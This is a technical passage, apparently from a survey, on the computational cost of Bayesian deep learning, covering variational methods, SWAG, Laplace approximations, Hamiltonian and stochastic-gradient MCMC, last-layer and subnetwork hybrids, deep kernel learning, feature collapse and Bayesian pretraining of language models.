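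IVON, an optimiser that Shen and colleagues published in 2024, greatly reduces the computing resources needed for variational training. It stores about as much as Adam, a widely used optimiser for ordinary training, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. IVON computes each gradient at weights drawn at random from the current Gaussian instead of at its centre, and estimates how sharply the loss curves from the way the gradient changes with the random displacement. That curvature determines each weight's variance, so computing the variances adds little work during training. However, IVON still treats the weights as independent, and averaging over its posterior still takes many passes through the network.

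Pierre Alquier compared the Laplace and variational approaches at Dagstuhl using PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how much worse a distribution over models can do on new data than on its training data. If such a bound proves that the Laplace approximation is consistent, meaning that it settles on the right answer as data accumulate, it also proves that the Gaussian variational approximation is consistent. Alquier also gave an example in which only the variational approximation is consistent. Alquier called this view biased and noted that ease of computation matters too.

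### SWAG

SWAG, which Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through late in training. Once the network has mostly converged, training continues with a modified learning rate, which controls the size of each step, so that the weights keep moving around a region of low loss instead of settling. SWAG records their values along the way. If one weight passed through 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0, its Gaussian would have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.14.

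Papamarkou and colleagues describe SWAG's extra computation as negligible. SWAG also covers more of the loss surface than the Laplace approximation, which measures curvature at a single point. But it still covers only one mode, and the spread of the path depends on the learning rate as well as the data. A larger learning rate makes the weights move more widely, so predictions seem less certain given the same data. A version that captures some correlations between weights also has to store several recent sets of weights, each as large as the network.

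### Keeping the correlations

Antorán Cabiscol's thesis presents a method that keeps the correlations between weights by drawing samples without writing out the covariance matrix. The computation needed for the exact linearised Laplace approximation grows with the cube of either the number of weights or the number of training examples times the number of outputs, whichever is smaller. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million weights, trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures with 1,000 possible labels, the smaller number is 25 million, and its cube is about 1.6 × 10²².

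Antorán Cabiscol avoids this calculation with stochastic gradient descent, the algorithm that trains ordinary networks. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, one can draw random weights from the prior, add random noise to the labels, and sample from the posterior by finding the weights that best fit both the drawn weights and the noisy labels. The thesis applies this kind of sampling to ResNet-50 and describes it as the first Bayesian inference at this scale that does not assume some of the weights are independent. Each sample requires its own optimisation, so the amount of computation grows with the number of samples.

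The kernel-projected posterior, a more recent method, fixes the shape of the Gaussian in advance. The Gaussian keeps the prior variance in every direction that leaves the network's predictions on the training data unchanged, and has zero variance in every direction that changes them. For example, in the model f(x) = a + bx, with one training point at x = 1 and a prior variance of 1 for each weight, raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the prediction at x = 1 unchanged, so all the variance is in that direction. The variance of the prediction is then (1 − x)²/2, which is 0 at the training point and 2 at x = 3.

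This result depends on the correlation between a and b. Without it, each weight would have a variance of ½, and the variance of the prediction would be 1 at x = 1 and 5 at x = 3. The model would be uncertain about a training example that it fits exactly.

In a deep network, the rule applies to the linearised model. The algorithm takes a random change to the weights and, for each batch of data in turn, removes the part that would alter predictions on that batch. After several passes through the dataset, the remaining change alters almost none of the training predictions. This takes about as much memory as training and about as much time as the same number of training epochs. A related algorithm stores a compressed summary of the directions to avoid, so it can estimate the variance of a prediction within a fixed memory limit.

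The results so far are mixed. On ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, the method had a negative log-likelihood of 0.422, the same as the network it started from. Other tests measured how well the uncertainty separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, using AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one (0.5 is chance). A network trained on pictures of clothing scored 0.94 when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, but a smaller network trained on the digits scored 0.26 on the clothing, much worse than chance. With a budget of three copies of the weights, the method also ran on an ImageNet model with 200 million weights. It scored 0.83 on volcanoes and 0.37 on odometers, neither of which were in the training images. Including correlations is therefore feasible at this size, but it doesn't guarantee useful uncertainty.

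### Sampling from the posterior

Sampling does not assume that the posterior has a particular shape. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) builds a chain of weight settings, each a random change to the one before. It follows a rule that makes the chain visit regions in proportion to their posterior probability. The rule uses only the ratio of two settings' posterior probabilities, so their shared denominator, p(D), cancels out.

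A chain that takes small random steps explores a space of millions of dimensions very slowly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses gradients to travel further. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a surface whose height is L(θ), gives the particle a random push r, and simulates its motion in small steps of size ε:

r ← r − (ε/2) ∇L(θ)

θ ← θ + ε r

r ← r − (ε/2) ∇L(θ)

After many such steps, called leapfrog steps, the final position is a proposal for the next sample. A perfect simulation would conserve the particle's total energy, L(θ) + ½‖r‖², but the computer's simulation does so only approximately, so an accept-or-reject test corrects for the error. If the energy has risen by Δ, the algorithm accepts the proposal with probability e^(−Δ). If it rejects the proposal, it records the old position again. A rise of 0.3 gives a 74% chance of acceptance, and a rise of 2 gives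 14%. With this test, the samples approach the exact posterior if the chain runs long enough, but every leapfrog step needs a gradient over the entire training set.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran this algorithm on modern types of network, however much computation it took, to learn about the posterior. They did not propose the algorithm for practical use. Their main network was a 20-layer image classifier with roughly 270,000 weights. They trained it on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, divided among 512 specialised processors.

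Their settings explain why so much computation was needed. They recommend a simulated path of length πα/2, where α is the standard deviation of the prior, which is about 0.702 for a prior variance of 1/5. They used steps of 0.00001, so each sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps. In shorter runs, multiplying the step size by ten reduced the acceptance rate from 72% to 22%. The final experiment used three chains, each with 50 discarded samples and 240 that were kept. These 870 paths required more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with a few hundred for ordinary training of such a network.

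### What the 2021 study found

On two image datasets and a set of film reviews, the sampled networks had better accuracy and log-likelihood than every other method compared, including deep ensembles. On the images, ordinary training had the worst calibration error, and the other methods' errors were similar to one another. The sampled networks' advantage over methods that need less computation therefore came mostly from better predictions, not better calibration.

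Izmailov and colleagues also checked whether the chains had explored the posterior. For 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, the pooled chains varied little more than each chain did on its own. But some weights differed greatly between chains, so even this run did not give an exact picture of the posterior over weights. This matters less for predictions, because different weights can give the same output.

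The samples also show why Bayesian averages can need many forward passes. For some images, the network's probability for the correct label switched between nearly 1 and nearly 0 as the chain moved. Individual samples can be very overconfident even when their average is well calibrated. Suppose 70% of samples give a label a probability near 1 and the rest near 0. An average of 30 independent samples then has a standard error of about 0.08 around 0.70, and reducing that error to 0.02 would take more than 500 samples.

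The results on unfamiliar data support the safety argument less. The sampled networks detected images from other datasets slightly better than deep ensembles, with AUROC scores of 0.857 against 0.853 for CIFAR-100 images and 0.881 against 0.853 for house numbers. Two detectors built for this task scored 0.967 and 0.991 on the house numbers. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, the most carefully sampled posterior did worst of all the methods, and when the corruption was severe, it did worse than even a single ordinary network.

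This weakens the case for using more computation to make inference more accurate. The 2021 study came much closer to the true posterior than usual and found that the network became less robust to corrupted images. Approximations that need little computation are often disappointing, and their distance from the true posterior is a natural explanation, but more computation won't necessarily fix the problem, at least for the usual priors.

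### Cheaper chains

Stochastic-gradient MCMC reduces the cost by estimating each gradient from a small batch of data. Its simplest form, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, is ordinary training with added random noise:

θ ← θ − (ε/2) ĝ(θ) + √ε ξ

The term ĝ is the gradient of L estimated from a batch, and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. The noise keeps the weights moving when they would otherwise settle near a minimum, and for small steps they visit settings roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. A related method adds momentum, as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does.

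Izmailov and colleagues describe these methods as biased because they leave out the accept-or-reject test and because the random choice of batches adds noise that distorts the distribution. But they need far less computation. In the 2021 study, one Langevin chain used 10,000 epochs, about 6,000 times fewer than the Hamiltonian run, and still beat it on corrupted images.

Even so, Papamarkou and colleagues wrote in a 2024 position paper that researchers still considered these methods computationally demanding for deep learning. The methods converge more slowly than ordinary training because they have to explore the posterior after finding a good region. Papamarkou and colleagues called for samplers that are as fast as ordinary training and still approximate the posterior well.

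### The claim that sampling is now affordable

Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* that sampling has reached that speed. They claim that, from a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the optimisation that found that point. With older methods and software, it took 10 or 100 times as long. Rügamer also co-authored the 2024 position paper.

The newer approach starts each chain from a network already optimised by ordinary training, which avoids a long search for a good region. It runs several chains in parallel to explore different parts of the posterior. It also usually omits the accept-or-reject test. Sommer and Rügamer argue that in large networks the test rejects so many proposals that too few useful samples remain. With small enough steps, they say, the bias from omitting the test is less serious than the errors from a poor starting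 point or too few samples.

They support the claim with results from recent papers. The table gives their three comparisons on images.

| Network | Weights | Dataset | Measure | Baseline | Sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | CIFAR-10 | Log-likelihood | −0.30 (ensemble) | −0.26 |
| | | | Accuracy | 0.90 (ensemble) | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Imagenette | Log-likelihood | −0.99 (ensemble) | −0.77 |
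| | | | Accuracy | 0.77 (ensemble) | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | CIFAR-10 | Log-likelihood | −0.56 (weight averaging) | −0.31 |
| | | | Calibration error | 0.014 (weight averaging) | 0.005 |

A log-likelihood of −0.26 means that the correct label typically got a probability of about 77%, compared with 74% for the ensemble's −0.30. For the vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, this probability rose from 37% to 46% without any gain in accuracy, which is the kind of improvement that Bayesian averaging promises. At 73 million weights it rose from 57% to 73%, but the baseline was weaker. That baseline was weight averaging, which combines weights from different points in training into a single network, so this row compares many networks with one.

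These are selected examples, and the first two rows come from earlier work by Sommer and colleagues. The accuracies are also low. A ResNet-18 usually reaches about 95% on CIFAR-10 when its training includes randomly altered copies of the images, so it is hard to know whether sampling would keep its advantage over the best ordinary training.

Sommer and Rügamer also compare running times on a small regression task, predicting the noise that an aircraft wing section makes. The network has three hidden layers of 16 units and fewer than 700 weights. A single chain with 1,000 samples had a better log-likelihood than variational inference, the Laplace approximation or an ensemble of ten networks. Matching the chain took an ensemble of 35, which needed more time even though its members ran in parallel on ten processor cores. Sampling was therefore faster at a given quality of prediction for a network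 this small, but each new prediction takes 1,000 forward passes with the chain and 35 with the ensemble.

The claim of equal computation compares sampling with the optimisation that comes before it, so a single chain doubles the computation of ordinary training. Ten chains need ten optimisations and ten sampling runs, or about 20 times the computation of training one network, although running them in parallel shortens the wait. This is close to the computation needed to train an ensemble, but the goal in the 2024 position paper was to obtain uncertainty with the computation of a point estimate.

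The evidence is also limited to small networks. A network with 8 billion weights is about 110 times as large as the biggest one in the table. Apart from an experiment that samples a fraction of a language model's weights, Sommer and Rügamer offer no results at that scale. They argue that the field should focus on models with hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of parameters, where accurate sampling is feasible and the tasks are still realistic. Many medical and scientific models are in this range, but the chatbots in the position paper's opening example are larger.

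### The cost of every prediction

Sommer and Rügamer say that once sampling is efficient, the main practical bottleneck is prediction. A trained Bayesian network has to store its samples and run them for every new input. They estimate that predictions from recent Bayesian networks can take up to 1,000 times as long as those from an ordinary network, even with the work divided among ten processor cores.

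Developers train a model once, but it needs computation for predictions as long as it is in use. Suppose an ordinary network uses one unit of computation for training and one for all its predictions. A Bayesian version with one chain would use two units for training and, with 30 samples, 30 units for predictions. The total rises from 2 units to 32. If sampling added no computation to training, the total would still be 31.

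Storage grows in the same way. At four bytes per weight, a thousand samples of the 73-million-weight network fill about 290 gigabytes, and a thousand samples of the 8-billion-weight network would fill 32,000 gigabytes. Sommer and Rügamer recommend keeping most or all of the samples, since disk space is cheap. But a processor must load the weights from disk into its much smaller working memory before it can use them, and the estimate of 1,000 times doesn't include that loading.

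They hope that distillation will solve both problems by compressing many samples into a smaller set that gives similar predictions. The common practice now is simply to discard most of the samples, but this can lose information that matters for rare outcomes. Which samples are worth keeping depends on the use. A few may be enough for an average prediction, but estimating the chance of an unusual error may take many more. Safety applications often need to estimate that chance, so compression may help them least.

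Another way to reduce the computation is to calculate the average directly, without sampling. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, does this for small devices, where repeated passes use too much time and energy. The method treats every weight and signal as Gaussian and passes a mean and a variance from layer to layer. Suppose a unit multiplies two inputs, 3 and 2, by weights with means 2 and −1 and variances 0.01 and 0.04, then adds the results. If the weights are independent, the output has a mean of 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4 and a variance of 9 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.25.

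On embedded processors, Klein's version ran several orders of magnitude faster than a simple implementation of variational sampling, partly because its software was written specifically for the hardware. The approach also loses the main advantage of MCMC, which is that it doesn't assume a shape for the distribution. If half of the plausible weight settings predict 0 and the other half predict 10, a single Gaussian peaks at 5, which none of them predicts.

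Sommer and Rügamer defend sampling against several objections. They accept that methods such as variational inference fit more easily into the usual way of training networks, which they blame on a lack of good sampling software. They also concede that nobody can guarantee that a chain in a large network has converged on the posterior, so sampling is an approximation too, but they consider it a better one in practice because it assumes less about the posterior's shape. Some simpler approximations have mathematical guarantees, but Sommer and Rügamer reply that these often depend on assumptions that fail for deep networks.

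Sommer and Rügamer also consider the complaint that nobody will ever store multiple copies of a model as large as GPT-5. They answer that any organisation able to train such a model can afford to store the copies, and that nobody else can train one anyway. They are probably right about storage, but their answer does not address the cost of running all the copies for each user. A company that could afford to do so could also use the same processors to run a larger model. They themselves suggest sampling only a small part of the largest networks and keeping the other weights fixed.

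## Hybrid methods that keep uncertainty in part of the network

Papamarkou and colleagues' 2024 position paper proposed hybrid models, an idea close to sampling only part of a large network. A hybrid has a probability distribution over some of its weights and a point estimate for the rest. The uncertain part should be where uncertainty is most useful and needs the least computation. Their examples are a Laplace approximation for the last layer, inference over a selected subset of weights, and deep kernel learning, which replaces the last layer with a different statistical model. If a hybrid's uncertainty estimates are as good as those of a fully Bayesian neural network, hybrids answer most of the objection that Bayesian deep learning needs too much computation.

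### The last-layer Laplace approximation

ResNet-18 turns an image into 512 numbers, called features, and its last layer multiplies them by weights to give each class a score. The last-layer Laplace approximation treats only these final weights as uncertain. With two classes, it works as follows:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, so that an input x always gives the same features φ(x).
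3. Compute the curvature of the loss for the last-layer weights, H = Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ) φ(xₙ)φ(xₙ)ᵀ + λI. Here pₙ is the network's probability for class A on training example n, and λ is one divided by the prior variance.
4. Invert H to get the covariance matrix of a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w*.
5. For a new input, compute the mean of its score, m = w*ᵀφ(x), and the variance, v = φ(x)ᵀH⁻¹φ(x). The probability of class A is approximately σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

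For a score m of 3, an ordinary network outputs a probability of σ(m), or 95%. The hybrid outputs 93% if the score's variance is 1 and 79% if it is 10. The variance is usually larger for an input whose features are unlike those of the training images. With two classes, correcting for the variance never moves a probability across 50%, so accuracy stays the same.

With ten classes, ResNet-18's last layer has 512 × 10 = 5,120 weights, excluding biases. Their covariance matrix has about 26 million entries and takes up about 105 megabytes. The whole network has 11.2 million weights, and their covariance matrix would take up about 500 terabytes.

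Predictions also need little extra computation, because the features are computed once and reused for every sample of the last layer. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) reports prediction times for the CIFAR-10 test images. An ordinary network took 1.2 seconds, the last-layer method took 1.7 seconds, and a Laplace approximation over all layers, with 20 samples, took 151 seconds.

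The last layer can be large. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet its last layer has about 2 million weights, and their covariance matrix would take up about 17 terabytes. Practitioners usually approximate this matrix as the Kronecker product of a matrix for the features and a matrix for the classes. Together these have only about 5 million entries, but the approximation loses some of the correlations between weights.

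### Confidence far from the data

Most modern image classifiers use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. In 2019 Hein and colleagues proved that these networks become overconfident far from their training data. Multiplying almost any input by an ever larger number δ brings the network's confidence closer to 100%. This happens because a ReLU network is linear within each of a finite number of regions, so the score grows in proportion to δ once the input is far enough out.

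Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights is enough to prevent this. The standard deviation of the score also grows in proportion to δ, so the ratio of the score to its standard deviation settles at a constant. For the input with a score of 3, confidence approaches 99.2% as δ grows if the variance started at 1, and 82% if it started at 10. The limit is always below 100%, but it can be very close.

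The proof covers classifiers with two classes and uses the approximate formula in step 5. It also applies only to inputs that grow without limit, which photographs can't do because pixel values have a maximum. It doesn't cover an unfamiliar object at normal brightness.

The experiments also somewhat favored the method, because Kristiadi and colleagues had already tuned it on one kind of unfamiliar input. They chose the prior variance to give high confidence on held-out familiar images and low confidence on random noise. For a network that separates two CIFAR-10 classes, the method lowered average confidence on noise scaled up 100 times from 98.9% to 50.6%, but it also lowered average confidence on ordinary test images from 96.3% to 76.4%. The gain on realistic unfamiliar images was much smaller. When a ten-class CIFAR-10 network had to detect photographs of house numbers, its AUROC rose from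 0.958 to 0.964.

### Choosing a subnetwork

The uncertain weights can come from any layer, not just the last. In *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (2020), Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues train the network as usual, roughly estimate each weight's variance, and select the weights with the largest variances. They then compute a Laplace approximation for this subset, including all the correlations between its weights, and leave the other weights at their trained values.

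Choosing the weights with the largest variances is meant to keep the hybrid's distribution over weights close to the full posterior. Daxberger and colleagues measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the weights are independent, the squared distance is the sum of the variances that the hybrid sets to zero. Suppose four weights have variances of 2.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the hybrid can keep the variances of only two. Keeping the first two gives a squared distance of 0.4, and any other pair gives a larger one. The method assumes independence only when selecting weights, and in their tests the assumption did much less harm there than in the posterior itself.

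A weight can have a large variance but little effect on the network's output. When Daxberger and colleagues first used variance estimates to select weights in ResNet-18, they selected some attached to units that were inactive on every training image. The data give no information about such weights, so their variance stays as large as the prior allows. The team switched to estimates from SWAG, which don't lead to selecting weights that training never moves.

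The final subnetwork contained 42,438 of the 11.2 million weights, or 0.38%, and its covariance matrix took up 7.2 gigabytes. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it had a better log-likelihood than SWAG or an ensemble of five networks at every level of corruption, although both were more accurate. Choosing the same number of weights at random gave much worse results. Even 1,000 well-chosen weights, with a 4-megabyte matrix, remained competitive with the ensemble.

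Nobody could compare this subnetwork with the full covariance matrix, which would take 500 terabytes to store. On a toy problem, where the network had only 2,600 weights and the full calculation was possible, a subnetwork kept more of the uncertainty between two clusters of data than a last-layer method did. Daxberger and colleagues also found that, for the same amount of computation, treating part of a large network as uncertain worked better than treating all of a small one that way.

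On ordinary hardware, the method can keep uncertainty in at most about 40,000 weights, however large the network. That is one in 200,000 for a network with 8 billion weights. *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2019) describes an alternative that places the uncertainty along a few directions, each a combined change to many weights. The directions come from the path that the weights follow during training. This alternative often gave better predictions than inference over all the weights, but storing each direction takes as much memory as another copy of the network.

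### Deep kernel learning

Deep kernel learning puts a Gaussian process on top of a network's features. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. A common kernel is exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is a length scale.

With a prior variance of 1 and a single noise-free training point, the variance at a new input is 1 − k², where k is the kernel value between the two inputs. This variance is about 0.01 at a distance of a tenth of a length scale and almost 1 at three length scales. Uncertainty therefore grows with distance from the data, as a safety application needs.

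Distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of whether two photographs are similar. Deep kernel learning therefore passes each input through a network g and applies the kernel k to the outputs, giving k(g(x), g(x′)). The network's weights are point estimates, so a prediction takes only one forward pass. According to Papamarkou and colleagues, the method is only marginally slower than an ordinary network and uses marginally more memory.

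However, Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, found that it can overfit more than an ordinary network. Training usually maximises the probability of the training labels y, averaged over all functions:

log p(y) = −½ log|K + s²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y + constant

The matrix K contains the kernel's value for every pair of training inputs, and s² is the noise variance. The first term is a complexity penalty, which is smaller when the training points are strongly correlated, and the second is higher when the model fits the data well. The balance between them works well for a kernel with a few adjustable settings. A network has far more, and Ober and colleagues argue that training can improve the objective by correlating all the points, including those that have little to do with each other.

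They found signs of this when they predicted people's ages from photographs. Training on batches of 200 images instead of 100 improved the objective but lowered the test log-likelihood from −4.74 to −10.43. On CIFAR-10, increasing the batch size from 100 to 500 lowered it from −1.13 to −1.45. When they froze the network after ordinary training and fitted only the Gaussian process, the larger batches did no harm. An ordinary network scored −2.05 on CIFAR-10, so deep kernel learning still did better.

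Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), who invented deep kernel learning, dispute Ober and colleagues' explanation of the overfitting in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*. Ober and colleagues had shown that the fit term always ends up at the same value once training has found the best overall scale for the kernel, and concluded that the complexity penalty then dominates. Wilson and colleagues point out that the best scale depends on how well the kernel fits the data, so fit still matters. Otherwise, training would give even simple kernels enormous length scales and produce almost straight lines. Their algebra is right, but the measured overfitting remains. They accept that the objective can be a poor guide to performance on new data and that the best training procedure varies.

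Ober and colleagues also tested a remedy: treating the network's own weights as uncertain by sampling them with Langevin dynamics. The log-likelihood for the ages, which can be positive because age is continuous, rose to 0.42. This weakens the case for hybrids, since the remedy was to extend the Bayesian treatment to more of the network. Sampling the weights also brings back the need to store many networks and run them all for each prediction.

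### Feature collapse

Frozen features create a more basic problem. A network may map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, which researchers call feature collapse. The score then has the same mean and variance for both inputs, so no distribution over the last layer can distinguish them. Classification requires only the features that separate the classes, so ordinary training does little to preserve any others.

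A small network shows how last-layer methods can miss uncertainty in earlier layers. It takes two numbers, a and b, computes the feature a + ub, and multiplies it by w. In every training example b is 0, so the data constrain w but give no information about u, and a penalty on large weights sets u to 0. Suppose w has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The last-layer method then predicts 2 ± 0.1 both for the familiar input a = 1, b = 0 and for a = 1, b = 50, which is unlike anything in training. If u has a prior standard deviation of 1, a full Bayesian treatment gives the second prediction a standard deviation of about 100.

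Subnetwork inference could in principle include u, but selection based on SWAG would leave it out, because u never affects a training prediction and so stays at 0 throughout training.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, measured the problem in networks trained on CIFAR-10. One version of deep kernel learning classified 93.6% of test images correctly, but its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.498, which is no better than chance. Another version scored 0.876. The authors then restricted the networks so that distances between features stay roughly in line with distances between inputs:

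α‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ β‖x − x′‖

The lower bound, with α above zero, prevents two different inputs from having the same features. With this restriction, the two versions scored 0.959 and 0.958. The restricted networks also had a different architecture, so some of the gain may come from that. The final model ran only 3% slower than an ordinary one.

The restriction only partly solves the problem. It preserves distances between pixel values, and deep kernel learning was meant to avoid relying on those distances. An image of an unfamiliar object can be close to a training image in pixels, and the restriction then allows their features to be close too.

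The last-layer method failed badly in one test by Kristiadi and colleagues, in which a network trained on handwritten digits was given random noise scaled up 2,000 times. The method had an average confidence of 99.9% and an AUROC of 0.096, while the Laplace approximation over all layers had 55.6% and 0.973. Fixed features are a plausible cause, though a badly chosen prior variance could have had the same effect. On the same test with a CIFAR-10 network, the last-layer method had an AUROC of 1.00 and the all-layer method 0.876, so applying the approximation to all layers isn't reliably better.

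### The argument that partial treatment loses nothing

Although most researchers regard hybrids as a compromise, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* that keeping uncertainty in only part of the network may sacrifice nothing. They prove that a network with random noise in only n of its biases, the constants added inside its units, can represent almost any distribution over n output numbers.

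A small amount of noise is enough because later layers can reshape it. For example, to predict a waiting time that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of M(x) minutes, a network can turn its noise into a uniformly distributed number u between 0 and 1 and output −M(x) ln(1 − u).

The theorem requires a wide enough network, bounded inputs and an output that varies continuously with the noise and the input. The noise must also enter before the last layer, and other units must carry the input forward intact. Last-layer hybrids generally don't qualify when they predict continuous quantities, because their Gaussian weights can only produce Gaussian predictions. Networks in which every weight is random don't qualify either, because the noise can destroy information about the input.

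The theorem is weaker support for hybrids than it seems, because it concerns the spread of outcomes for a given input, and its noise does not have to depend on the training data. It therefore doesn't address epistemic uncertainty, which should shrink as data arrive. Sharma and colleagues also note that for classification, a network with no random weights can already represent any set of class probabilities. Ordinary classifiers meet that standard and are still overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

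Their other theoretical argument is stronger. Full Bayesian treatment of a network has a special justification only if someone can compute the full posterior, so they re-examined the three Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains from 2021 to see whether those had done so. All three chains gave the same label for 90% of CIFAR-10 test images, but for fewer than 60% under some corruptions. Sets of samples redrawn from a single chain agreed on more than 94%. The chains had therefore explored different regions of the posterior, and even that enormous computation had missed part of it.

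Sharma and colleagues also ran experiments with four kinds of approximate inference on eight datasets. The largest used variational inference on a 28-layer image classifier:

| Uncertain weights | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 negative log-likelihood | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 negative log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.6% | 0.187 | 79.3% | 0.862 |
| All | 94.7% | 0.214 | 77.7% | 0.944 |
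| First layer | 95.7% | 0.187 | 79.5% | 0.861 |
| Last layer | 95.6% | 0.189 | 78.9% | 0.933 |
| Last layer and last block | 95.6% | 0.168 | 79.0% | 0.834 |

Treating all the weights as uncertain gave the worst results on both datasets. Treating only the last layer as uncertain was no better than ordinary training. Treating the block of layers before it as uncertain too gave the best log-likelihood. With the Laplace approximation, a hybrid with uncertain first and last layers slightly outperformed one with all its weights uncertain, despite having 900 times fewer uncertain weights. With SWAG, the best hybrid's uncertain layers were near the input.

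Variational inference assumes independent weights, so its poor results when every weight is uncertain may be due to the approximation. But Sharma and colleagues also ran small regression tasks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which makes inference much more accurate there. Making more weights uncertain improved predictions at first, then stopped helping. When the test data came from a gap in the training data, making still more weights uncertain made predictions worse.

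The best subset was different for each method, so a user would have to find it by testing on held-out data. After reading this paper and the one on subnetwork inference, both co-written by Eric Nalisnick, a reader might ask whether treating every weight as uncertain can ever help. It does help in the network with inputs a and b. Making only u uncertain would work just as well there, but someone would have to know in advance that u was the weight that mattered, and held-out data with b = 0 would not reveal this.

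### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks* (Carter and Sell, 2025) compares three ways of arranging the uncertain weights. The first runs a small Bayesian network beside an ordinary one and adds their outputs. The second makes part of the last layer uncertain, and the third spreads the uncertain weights over all layers. The prior orders the units in each layer and gives later units smaller variances, so that the first few carry most of the information.

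On a sine curve with 100 training points, the designs had 13 or 46 uncertain weights out of about 2,700. The spread-out design covered the true curve about as often as a full Bayesian network, and the other designs did slightly worse. But sampling the spread-out design took 551 seconds, compared with 689 for the full network and 255 for the last-layer design. On real data about the ages of shellfish, the separate Bayesian network was overconfident, while the larger versions of the spread-out and last-layer designs were almost indistinguishable from the full Bayesian network.

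Hybrids did much better than sampling the full network in their CIFAR-10 results, but the full network did so poorly that the comparison shows little about what hybrids give up. Sampling the full network took 26,192 seconds and gave a negative log-likelihood of 2.09 (lower is better), while a last-layer hybrid took 475 seconds and scored 1.37. A score of 2.09 means the correct label typically got a probability of about 12%, compared with 10% for guessing at random among ten classes. The ordinary network scored 1.30, better than every Bayesian version.

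Other recent work suggests that whether a variational last layer is enough depends on the task. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) compares full and last-layer variational versions of ResNet-18. The two versions detected unfamiliar images about equally well after training on CIFAR-10, but the full version did better with CINIC-10, a harder dataset with the same ten classes.

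Researchers disagree about what earlier comparisons found. A 2020 study by Brosse and colleagues applied dropout to the last layer alone, switching off random units there during prediction. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cites the study as evidence that last-layer dropout recovers only part of the benefit of treating the whole network as uncertain, because the features from earlier layers are fixed. Carter and Sell cite it as suggesting that making more than one layer uncertain adds little benefit.

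In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026), Joseph Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues made the most direct comparison, between last-layer and full versions of a linearised network. Earlier ways of sampling from the full version, including Antorán Cabiscol's, could be very slow on large models, so they wrote a sampler that also works on language models. Across regression, classification and language tasks, the last-layer version matched the full one with much less computation and memory, and often came close to deep ensembles.

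They also mathematically compared the probability that each version gives to the training data. The last-layer version gave a lower probability only when the number of training examples was much larger than the width of the network, and in experiments that gap disappeared after training. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features, not from the features themselves.

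The experiments are good evidence that the last layer is often enough. The mathematics is less relevant to feature collapse, because it describes networks with random weights, while van Amersfoort and colleagues trace the collapse to training. The full version in this comparison is also limited because it is linearised. It allows for small adjustments to the trained features, but it can't represent the possibility that quite different features would have fitted the data equally well.

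## Bayesian methods for large language models

A large language model takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain the model on trillions of tokens, then fine-tune it on much smaller sets of examples. The case for Bayesian inference is quite different at these two stages.

### Why pretraining may not need it

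In *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, Aitchison (2024) argues that Bayesian inference has no benefit for pretraining if the model sees each example only once. Aitchison had co-written the position paper in favour of Bayesian deep learning earlier that year.

Suppose that a certain opening phrase continues with "raise" 70% of the time and "cut" 30% of the time. A small training set contains the phrase once, followed by "cut". If training repeats this example many times, the loss keeps falling until the model gives "cut" a probability near 100%. The loss that matters is the one on new text:

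L(w) = −E[log Q_w(y | x)]

Here Q_w is the model with weights w, and the average is over the real process that produces text x and next tokens y. Nobody knows that process, so a Bayesian has a posterior over what it might be. Minimising the expected loss under that posterior gives the predictive distribution.

Training for a single pass reaches the same goal more directly. Each batch is a fresh sample from the real process that the current weights can't have adapted to, so its loss is an unbiased estimate of L, and ordinary training steps reduce the loss on new text on average. In the example, each new occurrence of the phrase brings a fresh continuation, and the updates balance out when the model gives "raise" a probability of 70%. On a second pass, the weights already reflect the batch, so its loss underestimates L, and training can lower it further by memorising.

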